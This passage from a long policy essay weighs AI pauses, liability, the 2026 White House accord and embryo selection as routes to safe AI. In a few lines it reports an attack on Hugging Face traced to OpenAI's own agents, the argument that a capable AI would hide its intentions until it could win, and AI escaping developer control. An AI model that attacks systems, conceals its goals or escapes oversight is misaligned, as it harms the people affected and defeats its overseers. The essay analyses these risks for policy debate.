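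The research group Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above 10²⁵ by June 2025, beginning with GPT-4. Developers now rarely publish their figures, but the leading models of late 2026 almost certainly exceed that threshold too. The pause would stop work on nearly all their successors, including many that nobody would call superintelligent. CongressDocket, an unofficial site that summarises bills, lists another Senate proposal, S. 2938, with a threshold ten times higher, which the Llama model would fall below.

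The EU also uses a threshold of 10²⁵, but a developer wrongly caught by it has to run extra tests and write reports, whereas the Sanders and Casar bill would require that developer to stop work.

Supporters can fairly reply that much specialised science falls below the line of 10²⁵ training operations. Training AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, took less than a thousandth of that. The permanent ban also depends on what a system can do, so a superintelligence trained with little computation would still be illegal, though officials would be less likely to find out about it beforehand.

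Some Democrats would target an activity instead. Senator-elect Abdul El-Sayed wants to ban recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design more capable ones, Crowell & Moring reports. Such a ban would also be hard to define, because programmers at AI companies already use models to write code, and a law would have to specify how much of that help to allow.

### Regulation or relinquishment

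In *Relinquishment or Regulation* (2001), the sociologist James Hughes answered Joy by arguing that governments should regulate dangerous technologies, through stronger international agencies where necessary, because relinquishing them would also mean giving up their benefits. Joy himself expected relinquishment to require inspections on an unprecedented scale, with some loss of privacy and commercial secrecy. An agency with such powers could presumably enforce safety rules too, which supports Hughes's argument.

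Advocates of bans reply that regulation relies on warnings, such as a failed test or a small accident, which may not come in time. Even a low annual risk adds up over the years. If regulation left a 1% chance of irreversible disaster each year, the chance of at least one disaster in a century would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

The same arithmetic applies to a ban. If there were a 1% chance each year that someone would break it and cause the disaster, it would fail just as often. The argument therefore favours a ban only if a ban would hold better than regulation. Landes raises the related objection that an American pause without an international agreement could help adversaries without reducing the danger. The sponsors would make such agreements a goal of American policy and use export controls in the meantime.

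Both sides can cite the Hugging Face attack. It was a warning before any catastrophe, and legislators responded within weeks. But OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents only after it was over. Yudkowsky and Soares would add that a system clever enough to defeat people would hide its intentions until it could win. That may be true, but it makes their position hard to test, because they could interpret a long run without accidents as a sign of either safety or concealment.

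Warnings are more useful for enhancement than for advanced AI. Regulators can withdraw a harmful drug, and a harmful gene edit spreads only as fast as people have children, so a government could halt the practice after a few births. The harm to those children might be permanent, but it would not threaten everyone at once.

Advocates also argue that it is safer to err on the side of a ban, because a legislature can lift one that proves unnecessary. However, lifting a ban cannot undo the harm it caused while in force, such as the death of a patient waiting for a treatment that advanced AI would have helped to find.

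## The case for leaving people free to enhance and to build

Opponents of restriction believe the burden of proof lies with whoever wants to stop an adult from taking a drug or a company from training a model. They argue that restriction violates a right, that it does more harm than good, and that governments cannot enforce it. These claims are often treated as one, but a person can accept any of them and reject the others. A ban on stimulants for healthy adults might violate a right even if it did no other harm and everyone obeyed it. Whether governments can enforce a rule depends on how rivals behave, while the claims about rights and harm would matter even if nobody cheated.

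### A right to one's own mind

The American lawyer Richard Glen Boire argued in *On Cognitive Liberty* (2001) that freedom of speech means little unless people also control the thinking behind it. He and Wrye Sententia ran a small campaigning group, the Center for Cognitive Liberty & Ethics. In a 2004 paper, Sententia took cognitive liberty to mean that nobody should have to take a drug or use a device that acts on the brain, and that the state should not punish anyone for choosing to, unless their behaviour endangers others.

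American courts have been much more willing to protect the freedom to refuse a drug than the freedom to take one. In *Sell v. United States* (2003), a dentist charged with fraud refused antipsychotic drugs meant to make him fit for trial, and the Supreme Court held that the government could medicate him by force only under strict conditions. But in 2007 a federal appeals court held that even dying patients have no constitutional right to drugs the FDA has not approved. A healthy student who wants a stimulant would have a weaker case than those patients did.

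The right is easier to defend as a moral claim. Bostrom and Roache consider the case for a negative right to enhancement (a right to be left alone) "very strong". They are less sure of a positive right, which would require the state to pay. They also argue that individuals are usually the best judges of an enhancement. Most people with a disease benefit from a cure in much the same way, whereas the value of better concentration depends on what a person wants to do with it.

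Supporters also point out that everyone already accepts many forms of enhancement. Bostrom and Savulescu (2008), in *Human Enhancement Ethics*, ask how modafinil differs from a good cup of tea, and note that learning to read physically changes the brain, often more durably than a drug does. The philosopher Michael Sandel objects that enhancement expresses a drive to mastery and weakens people's appreciation of talents as gifts. Bostrom and Savulescu reply that this is a speculative claim about psychology, since someone could take a memory pill and still know how much they owe to luck. They favour judging each enhancer by its own risks and benefits, and don't treat the comparison with tea as proof that all enhancers are harmless.

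When some people take enhancement drugs, others can become less free to refuse them because they have to compete, a pressure that Greely and colleagues recognised as indirect coercion. Defenders of cognitive liberty can answer that rivals who study late create the same pressure, and nobody thinks the state should limit studying. That is a good answer if the drug is safe, but a weaker one if it damages the heart.

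### Choosing a child

A right over one's own mind does not obviously cover choosing an embryo, because that mind will belong to someone else. Bostrom and Roache recognise this difference. They attribute most of the controversy over new enhancement methods to novelty, but say that genetic changes that children inherit may be an exception.

Supporters of embryo selection rely on procreative liberty, the freedom to decide whether and how to have children. The lawyer John Robertson gave the fullest account of it in *Children of Choice* (1994), arguing that the state should not interfere with reproductive decisions unless it can show substantial harm to others. On this view, parents may screen embryos because the result can determine whether they have a child at all. The argument is weaker for intelligence. Few couples would forgo having children just because they could not screen for it, and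 Robertson doubted that procreative liberty covered genetic enhancement.

In a 2001 paper, the philosopher Julian Savulescu proposed a principle of procreative beneficence, which holds that parents who can choose among possible children should choose the one they expect, on the available information, to have the best life. He applied this to intelligence as well as disease, even if selection increased inequality. He considered it a moral duty but opposed enforcing it by law, arguing that other people may try to persuade parents but should leave the decision to them.

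Embryo selection can be defended against the charge that it harms the child, because choosing another embryo would have produced a different child. Unless the child's life is so bad that it is not worth living, selection leaves the child no worse off. This defence does not extend to editing, where an error can injure a child who would otherwise have been healthy. It also does not address harm to people outside the family, such as classmates who face stiffer competition.

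The principle also requires little of parents while the scores predict IQ only weakly. Karavani and colleagues estimated in 2019 that choosing the highest-scoring of ten embryos would raise expected IQ by about 2.5 points. A couple already using IVF might accept that gain if it came without further treatment, but it is a poor reason for a fertile couple to start IVF.

Bostrom and Savulescu also report the philosopher Eric Juengst's reply to George Annas, who wanted a treaty to protect the human species from alteration. Juengst points out that a species changes with every birth and death, so a literal ban on altering it would require everyone to reproduce by cloning. This objection weakens Annas's reasoning more than his proposed rule, which is much narrower than a literal ban.

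### The cost to everyone else

In *Beyond Humanity?* (2011), the philosopher Allen Buchanan argues that enhancement can benefit other people too, and rejects the assumption that it mainly helps its user to beat them. Literacy gave individuals an advantage, but it also made everyone around them more productive, and it became more useful as more people could read. Buchanan expects many cognitive enhancements to work similarly. For example, if an enhancement helped an engineer focus and design a safer bridge, a ban would deny that safety to everyone who crosses it.

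The earlier example of two candidates and a pill shows what this argument requires. When both take the pill, they end up with 6 units between them instead of 10, so a ban that everyone obeyed would save them 4. Suppose each pill also brings other people a benefit of b units. The ban then costs more than it saves if

2b > 4,

that is, if each pill is worth more than 2 units to people who did not take it.

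The best evidence that small gains in intelligence are worthwhile comes from correcting deficiencies. According to Bostrom and Roache, people in iodine-deficient populations score 12.5 to 13.5 IQ points lower on average, and iodised salt costs about five cents per person per year. They cite an estimate that the cognitive benefits are worth 30 times the cost. But iodised salt restores abilities lost to a poor diet. The drugs available to healthy people typically improve performance on some laboratory task by 10–20%, which may not carry over to ordinary work. Buchanan's argument is therefore strongest for enhancers that do not yet exist.

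His supporters would say that restriction is one reason they do not exist. Companies avoid developing drugs they cannot get approved, and academics struggle to fund research on enhancement unless they connect it to a disease. The public does not notice this loss because the drugs were never invented.

Drug regulation can keep useful medicines from patients as well as dangerous ones. After Congress required drugmakers in 1962 to prove that new drugs worked, the number introduced in the United States each year fell by more than half. The economist Sam Peltzman concluded in 1973 that the law had cost patients more than it saved them, though other researchers dispute how much of the decline the law caused. Congress had acted because of thalidomide, a sedative that injured about 10,000 babies, mostly in Europe. Few of the victims were American because Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, had refused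 to approve the drug without better evidence of safety.

### Permissionless innovation

The policy analyst Adam Thierer defends a similar presumption for technology in general. In *Permissionless Innovation* (2014), he argued that people should be free to try new products by default, and that courts and regulators should deal with problems as they appear. He warned that a government that plans around worst cases will prevent the best cases from happening. His favourite example is the internet of the 1990s, when American companies could start online services without asking permission.

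Thierer would allow restrictions on a technology if there is a compelling case that it will do serious harm. He also expects existing law on negligence, defective products and fraud to remain in force. Donald Trump's former AI adviser David Sacks made much the same argument in September 2026, when AI executives called for a slowdown. According to The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, he told them to slow down if their models frightened them, but to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". He added that a damaging cyberattack would expose them to massive product liability.

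Federal officials have taken some steps in this direction. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer-protection and competition law, is investigating several AI companies. A White House task force is considering how existing liability laws could apply to them, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026).

Some legislators treat building AI as a right as well as a benefit. Montana's Right to Compute Act of 2025 lets the state restrict private, lawful use of computers only if it has a compelling reason and the restriction is narrow. That would protect someone who runs a model at home. Whether anyone has a right to build a system that endangers strangers is much less clear. Even Sententia's version of cognitive liberty does not cover behaviour that puts others at risk, and preventing mass deaths would presumably count as a compelling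 reason under the Montana act.

Waiting until harm happens before intervening works when somebody can repair the harm. A company can withdraw a faulty chatbot and compensate its customers, but nobody can recall a model after thousands of people have copied it. Liability also deters too little when the possible damage exceeds what the company could pay. Suppose a developer with $100 billion in assets runs a 1% risk of causing $1 trillion in damage. Society's expected loss is $10 billion, but the developer's is only $1 billion, because it cannot lose more than it has. It would have no financial reason to spend more than $1 billion to remove the risk.

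As a partial remedy, the law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed that courts award punitive damages for smaller accidents that could easily have been far worse, so that developers pay for the risk of a large disaster before it happens. This depends on smaller accidents happening first. The break-in at Hugging Face would be an obvious test of the proposal.

Delay can also kill people. Suppose that holding back advanced AI for a year would cost a million lives, because it would have found treatments sooner, and that an AI catastrophe would kill all eight billion people alive. The delay would still save lives on average if it reduced the chance of catastrophe by more than

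1,000,000 / 8,000,000,000 = 0.0125%,

or one in 8,000. Supporters of permissionless innovation answer that nobody can measure a change that small, and that the same reasoning would justify almost any restriction once someone imagines a large enough disaster. They also point out that a delay could increase the risk if it let less careful developers catch up. These are fair objections to the precision of the sum. They do not show that the risk is below one in 8,000, and several heads of AI companies have put it far higher.

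### Rules that protect the leaders

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry shapes regulation to its own advantage. Established companies can benefit from costly rules because compliance is partly a fixed cost. If audits and paperwork cost $10 million a year, that is 0.05% of revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion, and 20% for one that takes in $50 million.

FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson raised this suspicion in September, after Anthropic's Dario Amodei asked for an exemption from competition law so that rivals could coordinate to slow down. Ferguson said that companies that want both new regulations and such an exemption are asking for "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency" (quoted in The Indian Express, *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the smaller AI company Cohere, also objected to letting a few commercially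 aligned companies write the rules.

Europe's privacy law offers some evidence. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg studied the outside technology suppliers that more than 27,000 websites used before and after the law took effect in 2018. Within a week, sites had cut their use of suppliers by 15% for EU visitors. They were more likely to drop small suppliers, so the market became about 17% more concentrated, and Google and Facebook gained share. These changes had mostly faded by the end of the year, but they lasted among advertising suppliers.

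California's and New York's frontier AI laws are less open to this objection than a licence would be, because they exempt smaller developers from their main duties. Competition also looks healthy for now. A month before his warning, Ferguson called competition among model developers "pretty ferocious" and said the cost of building a competitive model seemed to be falling, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026). He was more worried about monopolies in chips, energy and construction.

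The administration's arguments conflict on how regulation would affect the leading companies. Sacks believes it would protect them from newer rivals, whereas Trump has said that strong rules would drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy".

### Rivalry with China

Trump's main reason for refusing to slow AI development is competition with China. "Whoever wins AI, wins," he said in September, and he has since insisted there is no second place.

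Trump's argument assumes that rules would slow American developers significantly, that Chinese developers would not slow down as well, and that losing the lead would be worse than the dangers the rules are meant to prevent. The first assumption is doubtful for disclosure and audits, which take up little of a large company's budget, but plausible for a pause. Trump also says the United States is "leading by a lot", which suggests it could take some precautions and stay ahead. His supporters could reply that the country could easily lose its lead, which is hard to measure.

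Winning the AI race is also worth less if the winner cannot control what it has built. An American system that escaped its developers' control could damage American hospitals and power stations no matter what China did. Trump dismisses that possibility as a hoax, so his disagreement with Amodei is partly about the technology. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who advises Trump, also thinks the risks are overblown. Nvidia sells the chips that AI developers need, so Huang has at least as strong a commercial interest in the question as the executives who want rules.

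### The White House accord

This view's main policy instrument is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document that Trump and six technology executives signed on 29 September 2026. AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* lists the executives as Amodei, Huang, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos attended the lunch but are not on AP's list.

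Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) sets out the four layers of control that the companies promised:

- Technical controls to monitor models during training and use for dangerous abilities in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and to stop them hacking into other systems.
- An internal team to check that the controls work and fix any faults.
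- An independent outside auditor to assess the same controls.
- An independent committee of the board of directors to receive the reports of both.

The accord has no legal force. Trump called it "morally binding", and the text leaves open whether Congress should eventually turn the steps into law. The text provides for outside auditors, not rivals, although Musk described the arrangement as companies "grading each other's homework", according to The Korea Times' *Trump touts AI boss pledge to self-regulate* (2026). The government does not appoint the auditors or prescribe a testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* explains. A company therefore hires its own auditor, which reports to a committee of the company's board.

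Supporters can fairly claim that the accord is quick. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed at a meeting on 3 December to have an internal team and an outside auditor in place by the end of the month, and minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. They will also "aim" to have their board committees meet by the January date. Under the FRONTIER Act, the largest developers might not have to hire a verifier until 2029.

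The record of a similar promise is mixed. In 2023 President Biden obtained voluntary safety commitments from many of the same companies. Two years later, Wang and colleagues scored 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed about keeping those commitments. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was 53%. The average for protecting models from theft was 17%. Companies may do more than they disclose, especially about security, but then the public cannot know whether they kept their word.

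Critics of the accord want penalties, and Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told AP that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the danger. Sacks and Ferguson's objection to regulation can also be made against the accord. The six leading companies that signed it will meet regularly to set standards for what counts as safe, without the public comment that a federal agency would normally have to invite. Crowell & Moring warns that these meetings may raise antitrust concerns, and plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination to slow AI development.

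Existing law could give the promises some indirect effect. The FTC can penalise companies that deceive consumers, and it has long treated a broken privacy promise as deception. It might do the same to a company that advertised an independent audit and never commissioned one. A court could also treat the accord as evidence of what a careful developer does, much as it might use a medical society's guidance. Both routes depend on how specific the promises are. Investigators could easily establish whether a company had hired an auditor, but they would find it much harder to prove that it had broken a promise of "robust internal controls".

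## The case for restraining AI while making people smarter

Joy wanted to restrain both AI and human enhancement, while Thierer's presumption in favour of innovation would leave both unrestricted. A smaller group of writers wants governments to slow or stop advanced AI but permit or fund human enhancement, so that more capable people can deal with AI later. This would nearly reverse current policy in the United States, where Congress has passed no law on frontier AI safety but blocks clinical trials of edited embryos.

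Bostrom supplied a general principle for this view in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, an outline of the book's arguments, calls it differential technological development, which means delaying technologies that raise the risk of human extinction and speeding up those that lower it. The principle alone does not settle how to treat enhancement, because smarter people might work out how to control a superintelligence but might also build one sooner. The outline also includes an argument against slowing AI, that society will prepare seriously only once a large research effort is under way. That effort now exists, so this argument has lost most of its force.

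### Making better researchers

Shulman and Bostrom (2014), in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement*, expected embryo selection alone to have significant but probably not drastic effects over the next 50 years. Much larger changes would need eggs and sperm grown from stem cells. A laboratory could take stem cells from a high-scoring embryo, grow eggs or sperm from them, combine these with those from another such embryo and select again. Each round would add a generation of selection without the wait for children to grow up.

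The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) calls this technique iterated embryo selection. In *New Paper*, a 2013 notice about the work, MIRI suggested that the technique might be one of very few ways to raise human intelligence enough to improve the odds of safe AI. The main technical obstacle is growing the eggs and sperm. *Iterated embryo selection*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites an older forecast that the first birth from such cells would come in the mid-2030s.

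Yudkowsky and Soares want to shut down the AI companies first. In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, on the website for their book, they explain why people might use the time to make humans smarter. They think alignment, the problem of giving an AI the goals its makers intend, is solvable but far beyond today's researchers. They compare these researchers to alchemists, who often believed they could turn lead into gold and could not tell that they were wrong. They think asking an AI to solve the problem would not help, because an AI clever enough to do so would already be dangerous and nobody could check its answer. They argue that people a step or two smarter than Einstein might notice when they were fooling themselves, and would still have human emotions and motives.

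Yudkowsky and Soares are unsure that this would work and want people to explore other options too. They accept that a team of geniuses might try to seize power. They would reduce that danger by choosing visibly altruistic people, enhancing them slowly and having them work in a well-designed institution. *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, an appeal to funders, scientists and policymakers on the same site, adds that smarter people might write better treaties even if they never solved alignment.

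The mathematician Tsvi Benson-Tilsen has built an organisation around the idea. According to Mother Jones (2026), he spent seven years at MIRI and concluded that neither he nor anybody else was clever enough to make AI safe. In late 2024 he founded the Berkeley Genomics Project, which is not connected with the University of California, Berkeley. It argues for editing embryos' genes and promotes the whole range of genetic methods, including stem-cell techniques. He wrote in *Accelerating strong human germline genomic engineering to make lots of geniuses*, an appeal on the funding site Manifund, that he had raised nothing and was living on his savings.

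The three versions have largely the same origin. Shulman was a research fellow at MIRI when he co-wrote the paper, Yudkowsky and Soares work there, and Benson-Tilsen gives Yudkowsky's opinion as his first reason for favouring enhancement. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among independent researchers would be.

### Hughes's answer to Agar

Hughes, the sociologist who defended regulation against Joy in 2001, reaches a similar view from a different starting point. He was one of four transhumanists whom Agar criticised in *Humanity's End*. In *Agar Was Right, Just Not About Posthumans*, Hughes (2026) now accepts much of Agar's reasoning but applies it to machines.

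Agar held that people have no reason to create beings with alien interests and incomprehensible powers, and that even a benevolent ruler would threaten people's independence if they could not understand it. Hughes thinks this objection is weak when applied to enhanced people. He argues that spectacles, vaccines and cochlear implants changed what bodies can do without creating a species with separate interests. He imagines a woman who receives a brain implant for dementia and then a gene therapy that slows ageing, but who is still somebody's daughter, votes and pays taxes. He adds that people are enhanced one at a time, through medical systems that democracies can regulate and fund.

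Machine minds could differ from people far more than any mammal does, and Hughes points out that companies are building them for profit without understanding them. He proposes "a conservative immigration policy for machines". Under this policy, a democratic state would decide whether to let AI with a will of its own emerge. It would examine the values and behaviour of any such AI that emerged, and extend legal rights only as the machines earned trust.

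Agar did not draw this conclusion. In *Don't worry about superintelligence*, a reply to Bostrom, he argued that fear of very improbable disasters should not delay the benefits of AI. Hughes can still use Agar's earlier reasoning, but he also has to show that alien machine minds are likely enough to justify a delay.

Hughes's defence of enhancement applies better to an implant or a gene therapy than to the plan to produce researchers smarter than Einstein. Iterated selection could put many generations of genetic change between a mother and her child, and Agar's objection would then regain some of its force. A milder enhancement would avoid the objection but might not produce anyone able to solve alignment.

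### A child chosen in 2027

A couple who choose an embryo early in 2027 could have a child that year, and the child would turn 25 in 2052. At 25, a researcher is still young to be expected to solve a problem that everyone else has failed to solve.

Forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI) vary widely. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from the research group Forethought, argues that there is a serious chance of AI far smarter than people within a decade. In July 2026, the forecasting site Metaculus gave a median date of October 2032 for the first general AI system. The Forecasting Research Institute's "Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines" (June 2026) gives much later medians of 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records). It uses a demanding standard that requires AI to outperform at least 90% of professionals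 in every mainly non-physical occupation, and its dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100.

| Median forecast | Delay until the child is 25 (2052) | Delay until the child has worked for ten years (2062) |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus: 2032 | 20 years | 30 years |
| Superforecasters: 2047 | 5 years | 15 years |
| Experts: 2050 | 2 years | 12 years |

*How much later than forecast AGI would have to arrive*

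The stem-cell version would add nine years to every figure in the table if the first such birth came in 2036, because that child would turn 25 in 2061. For comparison, the 2023 open letter on AI asked for a pause of at least six months.

A median also leaves a large chance of an earlier date. The institute's experts gave an 80% chance of AGI arriving before 2100, so their median of 2050 implies a chance of very roughly 40% (0.8 × 0.5) by then. If those figures are right, the plan might help even without restraining AI. However, the institute has said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

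Yudkowsky and Soares accept that enhancement is "not a plan for how not to die in 2028 or 2032". They think augmented researchers would need years or decades to work, so they would stop AI first. Benson-Tilsen also acknowledges in *Isn't AGI coming too soon for reprogenetics to help?* (2026) that genetic methods would be almost totally useless if AGI arrives within 15 years.

But Benson-Tilsen does not think anyone should be confident that it will. He argues that current systems get most of their skill from copying what people have written, and that people still learn from far fewer examples and are better at forming new concepts. METR's estimate that a frontier model can complete some tasks that take people 16 hours or more makes his argument harder to believe, though he could answer that such tasks resemble ones people have already done.

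He also argues that a late plan has some value even if AGI will probably come first. Suppose there is a constant chance h each year that AGI arrives, and that extra work on enhancement would make the world safe in 40 years instead of 50. The benefit is the chance that AGI arrives in between:

(1 − h)⁴⁰ − (1 − h)⁵⁰.

If h is 5%, this comes to about 5 percentage points, and if h is 10%, about 1 point. Lowering the risk of killing eight billion people by one point would save 80 million lives on average.

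This calculation favors enhancement because it assumes that AGI would be fatal if it came before year 50 and that enhancement would certainly work. If enhancement had only a one-in-five chance of success, the 5 points would shrink to 1. With h at 5%, AGI has an 87% chance of arriving within the first 40 years.

Benson-Tilsen's better argument is that a pause only postpones the danger unless people use the time to develop a lasting solution. On his reasoning, having enhanced researchers a year sooner is worth as much as making the pause a year longer.

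### Enhancing adults

Enhancing adults would avoid the wait for children to grow up. But no existing drug or implant comes close to what the plan requires, and editing the genes of an adult's brain cells is speculative.

Benson-Tilsen expects a powerful method for enhancing adult intelligence to take decades to develop. Geneticists can study living people to learn which variants go with higher intelligence, but researchers have no comparable data on changing an adult brain. They would have to try an intervention on a few volunteers and wait months or years to measure the result. Animals could help them test safety but not gains in human reasoning. The skull and the blood-brain barrier make it hard to deliver drugs or cells, and an adult brain is less able to adapt than a child's.

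If research began in 2027 and took 20 years, the first enhanced adults could start work in 2047, only five years before the child chosen in 2027 turned 25. The adults might also need years to learn to use their new abilities. Benson-Tilsen has a stake in the comparison, since he runs a project on the rival method. He says he would probably drop it to join a programme to enhance adults on the scale of the Manhattan Project, but no such programme exists.

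### Safety or speed

Smarter people may also build dangerous AI sooner. MIRI said in 2013 that it could not tell whether iterated embryo selection would help or harm. A smarter humanity might be wiser, but many people can work on AI capabilities in parallel, while safety research may be harder to divide.

Suppose dangerous AI is 20 years away at the present pace and a safe design is 40 years away. If enhancement doubles the pace of both, they arrive in 10 and 20 years. Dangerous AI still comes first, and legislators have ten fewer years to prepare. Enhancement would change the order only if it sped up safety work more than twice as much as other AI work.

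In *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025), Benson-Tilsen replies with Bostrom's reversal test. Few people think that making everyone less intelligent would reduce the danger, and it would be a strange coincidence if the present level were exactly the best one, so more intelligence would probably help. But someone who thinks AI is moving too fast could argue that lower intelligence would reduce the danger, since less able researchers would take longer to build AI.

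He also argues that doing good takes more understanding than doing harm. Anyone can cut a patient with a knife, but a surgeon has to know where to cut and how to care for the patient afterwards. If safe AI needs insight while dangerous AI needs mainly money and trial and error, making people smarter should help safe AI more than dangerous AI. This is plausible, but it does not show that smarter people will choose to work on safety.

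Benson-Tilsen expects many people with enhanced intelligence to see the danger of AI for themselves, and thinks other researchers would find it harder to carry on against the advice of obviously more capable people. He concedes that clever people can deceive themselves. Many signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* understand the risks well enough to warn the government but still work for companies that build frontier AI, which complicates his argument.

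Restraining AI would weaken the objection that smarter people would speed up dangerous work, because laboratories that had been shut down would have no such work to speed up. Brilliant researchers elsewhere might still find ways to train powerful models with less computation, which would make the restraint harder to enforce.

### Money, access and judgement

Some investors fund both AI and human enhancement. Mother Jones names Sam Altman, Peter Thiel and Marc Andreessen among the backers of companies that aim to optimise children's genes, and all three have invested heavily in AI. D'Agostino (2026) reports in *Optimized Offspring* that Altman was an early investor in Genomic Prediction, which in 2019 became the first company to sell polygenic embryo screening. Alexander Thomas, who has written a book on transhumanism, told Mother Jones that "the rejection of limitation" unites the two interests.

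An investor's motives are not evidence that enhancement would fail, and these companies can make money by preventing disease whatever happens in AI. The problem is political, because investors in both fields gain from permission to enhance and may lose from restraint on AI. Their lobbying could secure that permission without the restraint, which would make people more capable but give them no extra time.

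Enhancement could also widen inequality. D'Agostino reports that Orchid Health charges $2,500 to screen each embryo, on top of about $15,000 or more for a cycle of IVF. A couple who screened ten embryos would pay about $40,000 or more. The predicted benefit is small, at 2 IQ points in an image on the website of Nucleus Genomics, a competitor. Stronger methods would make unequal access matter more.

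Benson-Tilsen agrees that a minority with exclusive access to enhancement might escape everyone else's control. He wants enhancement to be widely available so that the majority also becomes better at restraining people who take dangerous risks. Hughes would rely on democratic governments to distribute it fairly. But a few hundred exceptional researchers might be enough to solve alignment, so a government that wanted only safer AI might not need to pay for wide access.

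Intelligence does not guarantee good judgement, either. Benson-Tilsen replies that judgement and wisdom are difficult mental tasks, which greater ability should help with. He also suspects that they are harder to enhance than intelligence, so he relies on enhancing many people. If one person in a hundred had the necessary judgement, regardless of intelligence, 10,000 enhanced people would include about 100 who had it.

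Those 100 would still choose their own careers. Parents who select an embryo in the hope of raising a safety researcher might instead raise a composer or the founder of an AI company.

### What would settle the matter

The plan depends on how long governments can restrain AI and on what enhanced people do with their abilities. If the Metaculus forecast is roughly right, governments would have to hold AI back for decades, and a five-year restraint would end while the children were still at primary school. If the forecasts with later dates are right, a much shorter restraint could be enough.

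Researchers could investigate the second question now by studying the careers of people who are already exceptionally able. They might count how many past medallists of the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, went into AI safety and how many went into making AI more capable. If far more went into making AI more capable, enhancement would probably speed up AI development unless governments had first restrained AI or changed what researchers are paid to do.

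## The case that competition defeats any rule

Holding AI back for decades while enhanced children grow up would require every company and state able to build it to comply throughout. Some writers believe no rule can achieve this because the advantage of breaking it is too great. Their argument applies to both laws and professional codes, whether the subject is students taking stimulants or the development of superintelligence.

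### Someone else will get there first

Vinge argued in 1993 that every advance in automation brings such a compelling economic, military or even artistic advantage that forbidding such advances by law or custom "merely assures that someone else will get them first". He expected progress to continue even if every government understood the danger and deeply feared it. He also thought that rules strict enough to make a superhuman machine safe would make it less capable than an unrestricted one, so competition would favour the more dangerous design.

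Vinge's argument works even if most developers obey the law, because a single violator is enough. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 survey that found 72 research programmes on artificial general intelligence in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. If each programme independently had a 99% chance of obeying a ban, the chance that all 72 obeyed would be 0.99⁷², or about 49%. But few could pay for a frontier training run. If only five could, the chance that all five obeyed would be about 95%, so the argument depends heavily on how many developers can compete.

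The inventor Ray Kurzweil (2000) replied to Joy in *Promise and Peril* that giving up technological progress would be "economic suicide for individuals, companies and nations". He also expected that abandoning broad fields would push research underground, where terrorists and other irresponsible people would have the expertise to themselves.

Kurzweil did not think every rule would fail, however. He wanted what he called fine-grained relinquishment, in which technologists give up particular dangerous products, such as tiny machines that can copy themselves in the natural environment. He also supported professional guidelines and oversight by regulators. People give up little by obeying a narrow rule like this, so they gain less by breaking it. Narrow rules are harder to write for a dual-use technology such as general-purpose AI.

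In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom (2009) proposed a more general principle, the technological completion conjecture, which holds that people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide, unless scientific and technological development effectively ceases. A government may stop funding the direct route to a capability, but general progress eventually makes it reachable with only a tiny effort. For example, if the computation needed for a given level of AI performance kept halving every eight months, a training run that costs $1 billion today would cost about $1 million in less than seven years, even if the price of computing did not fall.

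Banning one field would not meet the condition in Bostrom's conjecture, because research elsewhere would go on. But the conjecture sets no date, and Bostrom points out that obtaining a capability does not mean anyone will use it. A treaty that delayed superintelligence by 50 years, until somebody knew how to control it, would be a great success without contradicting the conjecture. Bostrom also accepts that the conjecture could be false, since some possible technologies may be too difficult to develop, or nobody may get round to developing them.

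### What a penalty has to outweigh

In the earlier example, a candidate who took the pill was certain to get the post if the other candidate did not take it. A weaker drug creates the same problem. Suppose two equally able students compete for a university place worth 10 units to each. The drug's price and side effects together amount to a loss of 1 unit for anyone who takes it. If only one student takes it, that student's chance of getting the place rises from 50% to 80%.

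| | The other abstains | The other takes the drug |
|---|---|---|
| You abstain | 5 | 2 |
| You take the drug | 7 | 4 |

*Your expected gain, in units*

Taking the drug leaves a student 2 units better off, whether or not the other student takes it. So both take it and get 4 units each, when they would have had 5 each if neither took it.

An expected penalty of more than 2 units would reverse the choice. If the university catches one user in ten, the penalty has to exceed 20 units, twice what the place is worth. If it catches one in a hundred, the penalty has to exceed 200.

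More generally, the drug is worth taking when

V(q − ½) − c > 0,

where V is the difference in value between winning and losing, q is the chance of winning for someone who takes the drug alone, and c is the drug's cost to the user. The expected penalty has to exceed the left-hand side. Raising the prize from 10 units to 100 raises the necessary penalty from 2 to 29.

A government can also discourage students from taking the drug by reducing V, which requires no testing or punishment. If the losing student could get a place elsewhere worth 7 units, V would be only 3, and taking the drug would bring a net loss (3 × 0.3 − 1 = −0.1).

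Vinge in effect claims that V is so large for greater-than-human intelligence that no penalty could match it. That is plausible if the winner could ignore the courts afterwards, but much less so for a stimulant that slightly improves an exam result.

### A race between AI developers

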